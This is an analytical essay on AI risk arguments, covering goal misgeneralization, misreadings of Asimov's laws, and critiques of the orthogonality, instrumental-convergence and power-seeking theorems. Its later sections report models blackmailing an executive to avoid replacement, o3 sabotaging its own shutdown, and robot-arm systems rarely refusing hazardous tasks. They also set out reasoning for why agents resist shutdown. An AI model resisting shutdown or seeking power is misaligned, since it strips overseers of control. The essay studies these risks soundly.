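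The clearest demonstration that a system can learn a different goal from the one its makers trained it on is still a small experiment. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to play CoinRun, a simple platform game, by rewarding it for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the agent tended to run to the end of the level anyway. It still dodged the obstacles on the way, so it had kept its ability to play. The agent had learned to pursue something other than the coin, even though the reward was exactly what the researchers wanted.

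This supports part of Yudkowsky's later account. An agent trained on a correct objective can still learn the wrong goal, and the mismatch can stay hidden until circumstances change. But the agent did not learn to run right at random, because in training this always led to the coin. Yudkowsky also expects a superintelligence's goal to look random to humans, and CoinRun provides little evidence for that. Bostrom, too, recognized the danger of unintended goals. Shortly before he told Ford about the paperclip factory, he described the alignment problem as partly a matter of preventing "a random, unforeseen and unwanted objective" from cropping up.

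People who draw different lessons from the example will look for different remedies. Someone who knows only the factory version may conclude that the owner needed a better instruction. That would have helped Mahmoud and colleagues' chatbot but not the CoinRun agent. The CoinRun researchers needed to vary the coin's position during training, or at least test the agent with the coin somewhere new before relying on it.

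## Did Asimov mean his laws of robotics to work?

One obvious remedy for the paperclip factory is a rule against hurting people. The best-known rules of this kind are the three laws that robots obey in the work of the American science fiction writer Isaac Asimov. His stories and essays don't support either folklore version of the laws. One version is that engineers could build them into real machines today. The other, which people usually offer as a correction, is that Asimov wrote the laws to prove that such rules must fail. This second version is partly true.

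### The laws in the stories

Slightly shortened, the laws are:

1. A robot may not injure a human being, or let one come to harm by doing nothing.
2. A robot must obey human orders unless they conflict with the First Law.
3. A robot must protect itself unless this conflicts with the First or Second Law.

Asimov traced the laws to a conversation in December 1940 with his editor, John W. Campbell, who said Asimov already had them in mind and only needed to state them. According to SF Encyclopedia's *Laws of Robotics*, the First Law appeared alone in "Liar!" (1941), and all three appeared in "Runaround" (1942). Decades later Asimov added a Zeroth Law, which outranks the others and forbids robots to harm humanity or let it come to harm through inaction.

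In "Runaround", two engineers on Mercury, Powell and Donovan, need selenium to repair the equipment that shields them from the sun. Donovan sends a robot called Speedy to fetch some from a pool, but he gives the order casually and doesn't mention that their lives depend on it. Speedy is an expensive model, so its makers have strengthened its Third Law, and something near the pool could destroy it. The order pulls Speedy towards the pool with a constant force, while the Third Law pushes it back harder the closer it gets. Speedy gets stuck where the two forces are equal and circles the pool, quoting Gilbert and Sullivan.

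Suppose, using invented numbers, that the order has a strength of 15, and the push from the Third Law is 20 at the edge of the pool and drops by 1 every 10 metres. The two balance 50 metres out, so Speedy circles there. If its makers had made its Third Law half as strong, the push would never have exceeded 10 and Speedy would have fetched the selenium. A more urgent order, with a strength of 25, would also have worked.

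The engineers first try increasing the danger, which only moves the circle. Powell then walks out into the sunlight, where he will die unless Speedy rescues him. The First Law overrides everything else, and Speedy carries him to safety. The men send Speedy to another pool with orders to get selenium no matter what, and it soon comes back with some.

Speedy got stuck because its brain weighs the laws against one another, and its makers had changed one of the weights to protect their investment. Journalists often describe its trouble as a contradiction in the laws, as Tangermann does in *Leading AI Models Are Completely Flunking the Three Laws of Robotics*. But the laws as written don't contradict each other here, because the Third Law gives way to the Second. A robot that followed them literally would have walked into the danger.

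In "Little Lost Robot" (1947), people weaken the First Law on purpose. The staff of a research base work in low doses of radiation that are harmless to them for short periods but ruin a robot's brain. Robots keep destroying themselves by rushing in to rescue people who are in no danger, so the managers order some robots whose First Law forbids injuring people but doesn't require protecting them. Susan Calvin, a robot psychologist, sees that such a robot could drop a heavy weight above someone, knowing it was able to catch the weight, and then decide not to catch it. When an irritated worker tells one of these robots to get lost, it hides among 62 identical-looking ordinary robots. It tries to attack Calvin when she exposes it.

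In "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), the machines that run the world economy have broadened the First Law to protect humanity as a whole, and they arrange small setbacks for people who oppose them. Calvin works out that humans no longer decide their own future. The politician she tells is horrified, but Calvin thinks it may be wonderful.

Asimov named this broader rule the Zeroth Law in *Robots and Empire* (1985). In that novel, the first robot to act on it can't be certain that harming someone will benefit humanity in the end, and the doubt destroys its brain. Nautilus' *Isaac Asimov Showed Us How to Avoid the AI Apocalypse* (2026) calls the law "essentially a doomsday clause", because it lets robots justify atrocities in the name of the greater good. Asimov had noticed the problem himself. The novelist Greg Bear, who helped to write authorised sequels to Asimov's books, thought he was "well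 aware of the dire implications". In *Foundation and Earth* (1986), the robot that lives by the Zeroth Law admits that the law was the answer in theory, but "in practice, we could never decide". It explains that a robot can judge an injury to a person, whereas humanity is an abstraction.

### What Asimov said about them

Asimov explained his purpose several times outside the stories. *Asimov's Laws of Robotics* (Clarke, 1993) quotes a 1964 introduction in which he recalled being tired of the stock plot where robots "were created and destroyed their creator". He granted that knowledge has its dangers but did not think they were a reason to retreat from it. His own robots were "machines designed by engineers, not pseudo-men created by blasphemers". In a 1980 essay quoted by Inside Science, he wrote that a robot should meet safety standards "as any other machine should", and that his robots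 were sympathetic "because they couldn't help it".

Asimov gave his fullest answer in *Isaac Asimov And The Three Laws* (1981), a guest column for the computer magazine *Compute!*. He noticed that people were quoting the laws "quite seriously" in books on robotics, and admitted that this tempted him to admire his own foresight. But he dismissed that idea as nonsense because, he said, the laws are obvious and apply to every tool. His example was a knife, which has a handle for safety, a sharp edge for cutting as long as this is safe, and tough material for durability as long as this doesn't interfere with safety or cutting. He applied the same order of priorities to the United States Constitution and to a person's diet.

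People often asked Asimov whether engineers would really use the laws once robots could choose between courses of action. He said yes, because he thought the laws were the only way rational people could deal with robots, or with anything else. He then added that whenever he said this, he remembered, sadly, that people are not always rational. Quoting his answer without that addition makes it sound like a forecast, when it was conditional on people being rational.

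The comparison with a knife supports less than Asimov suggested. A handle protects the person holding the knife but doesn't stop them from stabbing someone else, whereas the First Law forbids a robot to harm any human. Its clause about inaction also requires a robot to prevent accidents, which nobody expects of a knife. The column is a good argument for putting safety first, usefulness second and durability third, but it doesn't show that the three laws would control a machine able to interpret them.

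Asimov also wrote that the laws had "just enough ambiguity" to supply the conflicts he needed for new stories, and that to his "great relief" he could always find another angle. He could enjoy the loopholes as a writer and still consistently recommend the laws' priorities to engineers, as he did.

### The laws as a blueprint

In September 2026 the technology investor Tyler Winklevoss wrote on social media that Asimov had "asked and answered" the question of how to make AI safe in the 1940s, and that the leading laboratories could "hardcode" his laws into their models today. Novak (2026), in *Noted Brain Genius Tyler Winklevoss Thinks Isaac Asimov Already Solved the AI*, reported and attacked the post. Belief in the laws is much older than current AI. In *On Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics*, the novelist Robert Sawyer (1991) was already replying "Nope, they're not" to readers who thought the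 laws were guiding real research.

The blueprint version leaves out the fictional hardware. Asimov's robots have "positronic" brains with the laws built into the circuits, so a robot is "physically prevented from contravening them", in a description Clarke quotes. Characters in the stories sometimes explain that the familiar sentences are only a translation of the underlying mathematics. Nobody has this mathematics, so a developer who wants to use the laws has only the sentences.

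*Emergent Alignment* (2026) uses the Three Laws in its prompts. One prompt gives the model the laws, a question and an answer, and has it label the answer "ethical", "neutral" or "non-ethical". Another instructs the model to comply with the laws when it answers. A developer can do this today, but the model still has to decide what counts as harm, and nothing physically prevents it from deciding badly. Novak compares the proposal to telling a chatbot to "make no mistakes".

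Novak's main example is an AI that steals billions of dollars from a bank. If "injure" means physical injury, the theft breaks none of Asimov's laws, at least until the victims can't buy food. If it also covers financial loss, the AI may have to avoid much of ordinary business, where one person often gains at another's expense. Asimov wrote about this sort of difficulty himself. In "Liar!" a mind-reading robot tells people what they want to hear because it counts hurt feelings as harm. On Solaria, a planet in his later novels, robots recognise only people with a Solarian accent as human, so they can kill everyone else without breaking the First Law.

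The clause about doing nothing creates a deeper problem. Bostrom pointed out in *Superintelligence* that there is always some way to make harm to human beings slightly less likely. If the First Law means that a robot must keep this probability as low as possible, the robot will never act on the other two laws. If someone asks it for tea and there is a one-in-a-billion chance that a neighbour is choking, it must check on the neighbour first, then on the next neighbour, and so on. The paperclip maker that never stops recounting has the same problem. A threshold below which the robot ignored risks would help, but the laws don't contain one, and somebody would have to choose it. The robots in "Little Lost Robot" destroy themselves because they lack a sensible threshold, so Asimov had seen part of the problem by 1947.

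### The correction that goes too far

Novak ends by claiming that the "entire point" of "Runaround" is that apparently straightforward rules are not easy to follow. The story does contain that lesson, but his claim leaves out the ending, in which Powell risks his life, relying on the First Law to make the robot save him, and it does. The claim also leaves out the cause of the trouble, a careless order to a robot whose makers had altered the balance between its laws. An engineer could reasonably conclude from the story that people should give robots clear orders and not change the balance between their laws.

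The claim became stronger in retelling. Five days after Novak's article in Gizmodo, InternetUA published a Ukrainian summary, *Закони робототехніки для ШІ* (2026). It took the summary from the news agency RBC-Ukraine, which had taken it from Gizmodo. According to the summary, the main idea of Asimov's works is that even the simplest rules *inevitably* lead machines into logical dead ends, and scientists have called Winklevoss's idea too naive. But Novak is a journalist, and his article quotes no scientists on the question.

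Clarke, an information technology consultant, made a much better case. He treated the stories as a thought experiment in design and thought Asimov had intended to devise a set of rules that would give "reliable control" over machines. He concluded that the stories, taken together, refute the idea that any set of rules could do this. His claim is about what follows from the stories, so it doesn't require Asimov to have planned the failure.

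The stories are still hard to use as evidence, because Asimov needed something to go wrong in each of them to have a plot. Judging the laws by the stories is like judging the safety of aircraft from a collection of accident reports. The reports can show that a particular kind of failure is possible, and engineers should take them seriously, but they can't show how often it happens or that it can't be prevented. For the same reason, Powell's rescue is not evidence that a real First Law would work.

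The folklore correction fits some of Asimov's later fiction better than it fits "Runaround". In "—That Thou Art Mindful of Him" (1974), two advanced robots consider which human beings they ought to obey. They decide that they themselves are the best-qualified humans, and wait until they can take over. The laws thus lead to the kind of plot Asimov invented them to avoid. His last robot novels suggest that robots that obey the laws perfectly may still do people lasting harm by protecting them from every risk. But these novels came out more than thirty years after the laws. And Asimov still recommended them to rational people in the 1981 column, seven years after the story about the two robots, so he evidently didn't think the story had settled whether the laws work.

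Nautilus makes the point more carefully, writing that many of the stories "essentially showed how difficult it was" to apply the laws without disaster. That can be true even if Asimov did not set out to discredit the laws.

### Laws for people instead of robots

The laws have had some influence on engineering, chiefly as inspiration. According to Clarke, Joseph Engelberger, who built the first industrial robot, traced his fascination with robots to reading *I, Robot*, the 1950 collection of the stories, as a teenager. Governments have also cited the laws, and readers can easily mistake these citations for attempts to adopt the laws.

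In March 2007 the South Korean government announced it would issue a Robot Ethics Charter later that year, with standards for manufacturers and users. An official said the charter might reflect Asimov's laws. The charter was still being planned, so this remark isn't evidence that South Korea ever put the laws into force.

A working group of two British research councils drew up five principles for robotics in 2010 and published them in early 2011. The group started from Asimov's laws but moved the duties from robots to the people responsible for them, so none of the principles requires a robot to judge what counts as harm. The first says that nobody should design robots solely or mainly to kill or harm people, "except in the interests of national security". Asimov's First Law has no such exception. The other four make humans the responsible agents, require products to be safe and secure,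 forbid designs that deceive vulnerable users, and require that it be clear who is legally responsible for each robot.

The European Parliament did the same in its February 2017 resolution on civil law rules for robotics. In a recital, one of the background paragraphs before the recommendations, it wrote that Asimov's laws "must be regarded as being directed at the designers, producers and operators of robots", including robots with "built-in autonomy and self-learning", since the laws "cannot be converted into machine code". The passage denies that robots could follow the laws, so a reader told only that the Parliament endorsed them will misunderstand it. The resolution was also a request for legislation and bound nobody. The remark about machine code is now slightly dated, because developers can give a language model the laws in plain English, though the model may misapply them.

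In 2009, the roboticist Robin Murphy and David Woods, an expert on how people work with machines, proposed a full set of replacements for Asimov's laws in a paper called "Beyond Asimov". Their first law forbids people to deploy a robot unless the robot and its human operators together meet the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics. Their second requires a robot to respond to people "as appropriate for their roles". A hospital robot, for instance, might take instructions about medicine from a nurse but not from a visitor. Asimov's Second Law does not distinguish between the two.

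Murphy and Woods's third law gives a robot enough independence to protect itself, provided that it can hand over control smoothly and still obey the first two laws. For example, a drone that loses radio contact with its pilot should be able to stay in the air, then let the pilot take over without a sudden lurch when contact returns. Murphy and Woods wanted designers to think about who has responsibility and authority in the whole working system, since in practice people decide where a robot goes and what it may do. Woods called their laws "a little more realistic, and therefore a little more boring". They are also harder to misuse as a blueprint than Asimov's, because they obviously leave most of the engineering to do.

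### Do current models fail the Three Laws?

Some of the press now treats the laws as a test that AI has failed. Tangermann wrote in 2025 that a single research paper had shown "every leading AI" breaking all three. The paper was a study by the AI company Anthropic of what it called agentic misalignment, in which an AI agent acts against the organisation it works for. FOX 29's *AI willing to let humans die, blackmail to avoid shutdown, report finds* reports that the study tested 16 models, all in simulated workplaces.

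The researchers in the study did not test the Three Laws. As Kannegieter describes it, they told each model that a company had bought it to handle email, gave it a harmless goal such as promoting American manufacturing, and let it read the company's messages. In one scenario, the messages showed that the company was changing direction and would replace the model immediately, and that the executive in charge was having an affair. Many models tried to blackmail him. Nolan (2025), in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*, reported the highest rate, as "up to" in the headline indicates.

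The researchers had also made the gentler options look hopeless by telling the models that the company's decision-makers were unavailable and that writing to them wouldn't change their minds. Kannegieter notes that the models misbehaved "at least when they had reason to believe" that ethical strategies would fail. Tangermann drops this qualifier and writes that they "happily resorted" to blackmail. The qualifier makes the rates a poor guide to how often models would do this in an ordinary office. It doesn't excuse the models, since a robot with a working First Law wouldn't blackmail anyone however few options it had.

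Tangermann's case is strongest on the First Law, since blackmail is plainly meant to harm someone. It is weaker on the Second, because humans had instructed the models to pursue the goal they were defending, and the company's change of plan conflicted with it. Asimov's laws contain no rule for choosing between people who want different things. Tangermann's other example is better. OpenAI's model o3 sabotaged its shutdown mechanism even though the research firm Palisade had explicitly told it to allow itself to be shut down. Disobeying an order to keep itself running breaks both the Second Law and the Third. But the example can't show that the laws don't work, because nobody had built them into o3.

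Other researchers have tested the laws more directly. In the ASIMOV Benchmark, the set of test questions from *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), a model is given a scene and an instruction and judges whether carrying out the instruction would be desirable. The model answers with and without a written "constitution", such as the Three Laws, and the researchers compare its answers with people's. *SciFi-Benchmark* scores versions of the laws that Google's Gemini had amended, in some cases several times, alongside alternatives such as the Hippocratic Oath. Such tests are a sensible way to find out whether written rules improve a model's judgement, but a model that gives the right answer about a scene may still act differently when it controls a machine.

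*AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) describes a September 2026 experiment in which the research group Robocurve put three AI systems in control of real robot arms and repeatedly told them to carry out five hazardous tasks. The systems explicitly refused in 22 of 300 trials, and 20 of those refusals came from one model on one task. If Robocurve divided the trials evenly, that model refused that task all 20 times, and the other 280 trials produced only two refusals. A robot with Asimov's laws would have refused any order it expected to injure a person, though a staged test with no person in danger might not have triggered the First Law. Popular AI concludes that a model's willingness to refuse is a weak safeguard and that the machinery needs its own limits. This is close to Asimov's argument about the knife, whose handle protects the user's fingers without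 any understanding of injury.

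## What do the main arguments for AI risk claim, and what are they said to prove?

People who worry about advanced AI often argue that a machine could come to protect itself without being designed to, because shutdown would stop it from doing whatever it was trying to do. They commonly cite Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, Stephen Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and a set of theorems by Alexander Turner and colleagues. All three come with conditions that both supporters and critics tend to leave out. With those conditions included, the texts give good reasons to think a dangerous AI is possible, but they don't show how likely it is.

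### Which goals could an intelligent machine have?

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) defined the *orthogonality thesis* as the claim that almost any level of intelligence "could in principle be combined" with almost any final goal. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. A machine could use that skill to cure diseases or count the grains of sand on a beach. The thesis is a reply to people who expect a sufficiently clever machine to become kind automatically.

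In a footnote, Bostrom wrote that almost any combination of intelligence and goals is "logically possible", but that giving a superintelligence a particular goal might still be hard in practice. He also allowed exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory for complicated goals, and a mind with "an urgent desire to be stupid" might not stay intelligent for long.

The thesis therefore has no bearing on which goals developers will produce. In the same paper, Bostrom wrote that a superintelligence that values only the decimals of pi would be "probably technically easier" to build than one that values human welfare, but this is a separate claim, and he barely argued for it. It was more plausible in 2012, when one could imagine programmers writing the goal in code. They could have specified the pi goal in a few lines, while nobody could write the code for human welfare. Developers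 now get general ability by training models on human writing, and it is far from obvious how they would make such a model value only the decimals of pi.

Yudkowsky has used a stronger version of the orthogonality thesis, which includes the claim that "moral internalism is false". The economist Bryan Caplan quoted and answered this version in a 2016 blog post. Moral internalism is the view that anyone who judges an act to be right is thereby motivated to do it. An internalist must reject Yudkowsky's version but can accept Bostrom's. Bostrom pointed out that even if moral facts motivate everyone who fully understands them, a machine might plan very well and still lack whatever it takes to understand them.

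Yudkowsky concluded that unfriendly AI is a critical problem partly because AI is not "automatically nice". Caplan agreed that it isn't, but called this "a flimsy reason to worry", since no species is automatically nice either. He thought the argument needed a different premise, that AIs have "a non-trivial chance of being dangerously un-nice". He was right that the original premise was not enough, but he found the new one plausible only because governments would build such AIs on purpose. That overlooks accidents, such as a tutoring program that leaks answers without its developers intending it to.

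### Drives that designers can counteract

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007, published 2008), the American computer scientist Stephen Omohundro gave an early account of what such accidents might lead to. He argued that certain drives will appear in "sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design", and defined drives as tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted".

Omohundro's standard example was a robot that wants only to play chess. He explained the reasoning in a March 2008 talk, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro 2009). Better algorithms would improve all the robot's future games, so it has a reason to improve itself. If someone changed its goal, its future behaviour would be bad by its present standards, so it has a reason to protect the goal. It can't play chess when switched off, and it can play more or better chess with more computers and energy.

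Omohundro also used a result from economics to argue that self-improving machines will become more consistent. Suppose an agent prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. It will drive in circles, wasting fuel and never ending up better off by its own standards. A machine that can inspect and rewrite itself has a reason to remove such flaws, and one without them behaves as if it were maximising a single score.

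He listed three exceptions to the claim about protecting goals. The first is a goal that refers to itself, such as wanting the goal stored in one's memory to be zero. The second is a goal that takes up so much storage that deleting part of it is worthwhile. In the third, which he called the most interesting, a machine gives itself a desire for revenge and lets its rivals see this, so that they leave the machine alone.

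The phrase "unless explicitly counteracted" makes the paper a warning to designers, and its abstract says that intelligent systems "will need to be carefully designed". Omohundro put it more strongly elsewhere. In the talk, he said that unless a chess robot was designed very carefully, it would resist being switched off, steal resources and behave "like a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". He also called it "a hopeless task" to keep such systems from improving themselves, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that designers can counteract the drives. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), posted on his website, goes further and says the robot "will become a killer", because nothing in its goal counts against murder.

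The press version is therefore closer to Omohundro's argument than one might expect. Hot Air's *Why there will be a robot uprising* (2014) quotes the lines just before the killer sentence and concludes that a more logical robot is more likely to "fight you to the death". It exaggerates by blaming logic, whereas in Omohundro's argument the danger comes from a goal that leaves out human life. If the goal gave human life enough weight, better logic would make the robot safer.

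Other summaries omit the words "sufficiently advanced". EA Forum's *Basic AI drive*, a reference page for people interested in effective altruism, ascribes the drives to "virtually any AI system", though it keeps the clause about counteracting them. *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a critique from Responsible Intelligent Systems, also omits the words and takes the paper to be about "AIs of the kind we already have", whose goals will always justify the means. This reading has some basis, because Omohundro told his audience in 2008 that his argument covered all the systems discussed at their conference. But he was describing what those systems would do once they became powerful enough, and a chess program on a phone has no representation of being switched off.

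Omohundro (2016) gave the most careful version in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, arguing that if your goal is to play good chess, and you play no chess when you are off, you should try to stay on. This is hard to deny, but it is a much weaker claim than the sentence about the killer. Forecasting a real system's behaviour would also require showing that the system has such a goal and acts on it consistently. Omohundro added that he had "seen no evidence" that giving AI goals aligned with human values is extremely hard, although simple proposals tend to bring back the same behaviour in a more complicated form.

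Human behaviour is hard to reconcile with the stronger versions of Omohundro's thesis. *AI prediction case study 5*, an assessment of the thesis, points out that if AIs could have any motivation a human has, people ought to show the same drives. But many people turn down high-powered careers, and some avoid becoming more rational on principle, like the Puritan John Cotton, who thought learning and wit made a person fitter "to act for Satan". The objection shows that a creature can be intelligent without being a maximiser. It doesn't refute the argument about a chess maximiser, because people don't maximise anything very consistently.

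Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests a psychological urge. Most people have good reason to file a tax return, he noted, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it. His own version is the *instrumental convergence thesis*, which holds that some means would help across a wide range of final goals and situations, so "many intelligent agents" are likely to pursue them. His examples include survival, better technology and resources.

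The paper's most alarming prediction is that a machine would spread through space, gathering resources without limit. Bostrom made this prediction only about a superintelligence with no serious rivals and with technology that makes expansion very easy. He wrote that an agent without the technology, or one facing equally powerful competitors, may find that gathering more resources isn't worth the effort. People can easily omit these conditions when they cite the thesis to show that any AI would want to take over the world.

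### A theorem about the best route

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) aimed to give part of this argument a mathematical basis using *Markov decision processes*, which are simple models of choice. Each model has a set of states, actions that lead from one state to another, and a reward for being in each state. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible.

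Suppose an agent can go directly to an end state A, or to a hub from which it can move on to B, C or D. Once it reaches an end state, it stays there forever and collects that state's reward at every step. The four rewards are independent draws from one continuous distribution, so ties never happen and each state has a one in four chance of being the best. If the agent is patient enough that only the end state matters, its best route passes through the hub whenever the best state is B, C or D, which happens three times in four.

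If A is shutdown, the agent does better by avoiding it under three-quarters of the possible goals. The calculation assumes only that the agent has more outcomes to choose from if it avoids shutdown. It doesn't assume that the agent fears death or loves power.

The rewards don't have to be random. Any four different numbers, such as 10, 6, 3 and 1, can be assigned to the four end states in 24 ways. A gets the 10 in only six of them, so the hub is the better choice in the other 18. Turner and colleagues call the set of all reassignments an *orbit*. They proved that, under certain conditions, when one set of outcomes contains a copy of another, the larger set contains the best outcome in at least as many reassignments as the smaller one does. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) strengthened this result in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. For a small map in which shutdown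 is one of four end states, they showed that avoiding shutdown is best in at least three-quarters of every orbit. They suggested that in Pac-Man, perhaps only one reward function in a million makes it best to die immediately.

The figure of three-quarters depends on several assumptions, including patience. Let γ, a number between 0 and 1, be how much the agent values a reward one step later compared with the same reward now. Suppose the hub has a reward too. Write a for A's reward, h for the hub's and M for the largest of the other three. Going to the hub is better when

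a < (1 − γ)h + γM.

If every reward is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, the chance of this is the average value of the right-hand side. Since h averages 1/2 and M averages 3/4, the chance is 1/2 + γ/4. It rises from 1/2 for an agent that counts only the next reward (γ = 0) to nearly 3/4 for one that counts later rewards almost as much (γ close to 1). The result depends at least as much on the other assumptions.

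| Version of the example | Chance that the hub is the better first move |
|---|---|
| Very patient agent, all rewards between 0 and 1 | 3/4 |
| Agent cares only about the next reward | 1/2 |
| Patient agent; B, C and D always have equal rewards | 1/2 |
| Patient agent; A's reward is between 0 and 2 | 3/8 |
| Patient agent; A is replaced by nine separate end states | 1/4 |
| Patient agent; designers always give A the largest reward | 0 |

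In every version in the table, the agent is optimal and knows the whole map. The versions differ only in the rewards, the map and the agent's patience, but these differences can weaken, reverse or remove the tendency to avoid A.

The word "power" in the title also has a technical meaning. The power of a state s is

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)],

where V* is the most the agent can collect starting from s, R(s) is the reward for s itself, and E is an average over possible reward functions. In the example, A has a power of 1/2 and the hub has 3/4. Power in this sense is roughly how well an agent could do, on average, if one didn't yet know its goal. It need not come at anyone's expense. Nor is seeking it always the best policy. In an appendix, Turner and colleagues describe a map on which the move with more power (0.75 against 0.67) is the right first move only one time in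 three, because for most goals it is a detour.

"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" is fairly open about how its model differs from real AI. It notes that some reassignments of reward may be likelier than others, that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, and that learning systems are rarely optimal. It says its results "do not mathematically *prove*" that superintelligent agents will seek power. But the same discussion claims that agents of the kind it studies "would generally stop us from deactivating them, if physically possible", and conjectures that optimal policies tend to gather resources at other agents' expense. People who overstate the theorem can therefore quote the paper in support.

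### Turner's doubts and Thorstad's objections

Turner later became one of the work's harsher critics. In May 2023 he added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, the blog post that introduced the work. He called the post beautiful, "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". He thought it gave "a cripplingly unrealistic picture" of what reward does, and expected it to harm the intuitions of researchers who read it unprepared.

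He objects to the step from reward to goal. The agent in the theorem takes a reward function and finds the policy that collects the most reward. In training, reward strengthens whatever the system has just done, much as Turing described in 1950. The resulting system may pursue a different goal, or may not pursue any goal very consistently. In CoinRun, an agent that had been rewarded only for reaching the coin kept running to the end of the level, so a theorem about the best way to collect coins would have predicted its behaviour poorly.

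The paper's abstract changed in the same direction. The 2021 version referred to agents that seek power in pursuit of "the objectives we specify for them". A revised version changed this to "their objectives", which no longer implies that a system adopts the objective its designers wrote down. According to Turner's note, the 2022 follow-up paper also moved away from optimal policies and treated reward more realistically. But it still counts alternative settings, so someone still has to show which settings real developers are likely to choose.

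The philosopher David Thorstad, an outside critic, disputes the inference in two papers, *What power seeking theorems do not show* and *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). The 2026 paper deals with informal arguments as well as theorems, and divides instrumental convergence into three claims of increasing strength. The weakest is that power would help with many goals. A stronger one is that many agents will pursue power. The strongest, which he calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, is that many agents are likely to pursue power so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

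In stating his thesis, Bostrom moves from the weakest claim to the middle one with the word "implying", which Thorstad thinks is too quick. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. To predict what an agent will do, we have to know everything it values and how much.

He has two main objections to the counting argument. The first replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. Dreamland has more states than the rest of the map, so by the theorem's method most goals favour going there, as they do in the table when A becomes nine end states. If the method is sound, designers can make AI safe by adding a Dreamland. But if a sensible agent would see that all the sheep are much alike,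 then counting states is also a bad way to predict what it will do about shutdown.

The other objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, not on reassignments of them. Suppose Thorstad can help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and values these outcomes at 1, −100, −150 and −500. In 18 of the 24 possible reassignments of these values, one of the crimes ranks highest. This is the same three-quarters as in the hub example, but we can't infer from it whether he is dangerous, because his upbringing didn't pick his values by shuffling them, and training doesn't pick an AI's values that way either. The objection is convincing against anyone who uses the fraction as a probability.

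Thorstad also argues, less convincingly, that avoiding shutdown matters mainly for an agent that already intends to disempower humanity, so proving that agents avoid shutdown doesn't show that they are dangerous. But the theorem also covers agents with harmless goals. If one of those resists shutdown, its operators have lost some control over it, even if this falls far short of a catastrophe.

Thorstad also relies on what language models seem to understand about morality. He told OpenAI's GPT-4o to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up its research. It refused, and gave sensible moral reasons. This is decent evidence that a modern model won't misread an instruction as crudely as the AIs in older examples do, but much poorer evidence about what a model will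 do when it acts instead of answering questions. Later in the paper, Thorstad expects a superintelligence to "reliably conclude" that removing itself would be better than disempowering humanity. Even if it does, it may not care, which is the possibility the orthogonality thesis is about.

### What a forecast would need

Supporters of the risk argument can reply that they don't need a claim as strong as Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's version, which Thorstad sets out, has six premises: that powerful AI agents will become feasible by 2070, that people will have strong incentives to build them, that aligned ones will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use, that *some* of the misaligned ones will seek power over humans, that this will grow until humanity is disempowered, and that the result will be an existential catastrophe.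 Carlsmith's argument needs a claim about only some of the systems that people deploy, while Thorstad's strongest claim is about "a wide range of intelligent agents".

Even if each AI system is unlikely to seek power dangerously, the chance that at least one does can be high. Suppose developers train 200 powerful systems independently, and each has a 1 per cent chance of turning out to seek power dangerously. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87 per cent, even though nearly all the systems are harmless. Real systems are not independent, since developers copy one another's methods, and the good systems might outmatch a single bad one. But showing that most AI agents would leave humanity alone is not enough to answer Carlsmith's argument.

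Carlsmith's argument still depends on four claims that none of the three source texts establishes. Training must produce systems that pursue goals consistently across many situations, and those goals must extend far enough into the future for shutdown to matter. For these systems, the gain from seizing power must also outweigh everything else they value, and they must be able to seize it.

Hadshar's *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) found strong evidence that AI systems exploit badly specified objectives, but no public example of misaligned power-seeking. She still thought that "strong conceptual arguments and formal proofs" justified a stronger expectation that some systems would seek power. Her conclusion is modest, but the proofs add little support for it without evidence that trained systems resemble optimal ones. Most of the proofs build on Turner's model,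 and Turner himself rejected its relevance that same year. One of the six researchers Hadshar interviewed, who admitted to "pulling this out of the air a little bit", put perhaps 60 per cent of the weight on conceptual arguments and 40 per cent on examples.

Hadshar's finding about examples is now out of date. In the 2025 tests, OpenAI's o3 sabotaged its own shutdown against orders, and many of the models in Anthropic's simulated offices tried blackmail to avoid being replaced. Nobody had designed these systems to protect themselves, and their behavior is roughly what Omohundro predicted. It also counts against relying on moral understanding as a safeguard, because these models could have explained why blackmail is wrong.

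Other experiments concern how bad goals or habits might arise. After extra training on insecure code, GPT-4o, which gave Thorstad a reassuring answer, sometimes said that AI should enslave humans. The AI systems that controlled Robocurve's robot arms seldom refused a hazardous task, though they weren't seeking power. This suggests that a model's refusals in conversation are a poor guide to what it will do when it controls a machine.

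These results give more support to Carlsmith's premise that some systems will seek power than to his premise that the problem will grow until humanity is disempowered. Anthropic's researchers gave the models their goal, so the blackmail doesn't show that training had produced a lasting final goal. The o3 result doesn't show what caused the model's behaviour. The model may have worked out that it needed to keep running, or it may have learned in training to finish its tasks and treated the shutdown as an obstacle. None of the experiments showed anything like Bostrom's machine gathering resources without limit, and none measured how often the behaviour they found occurs in ordinary use.

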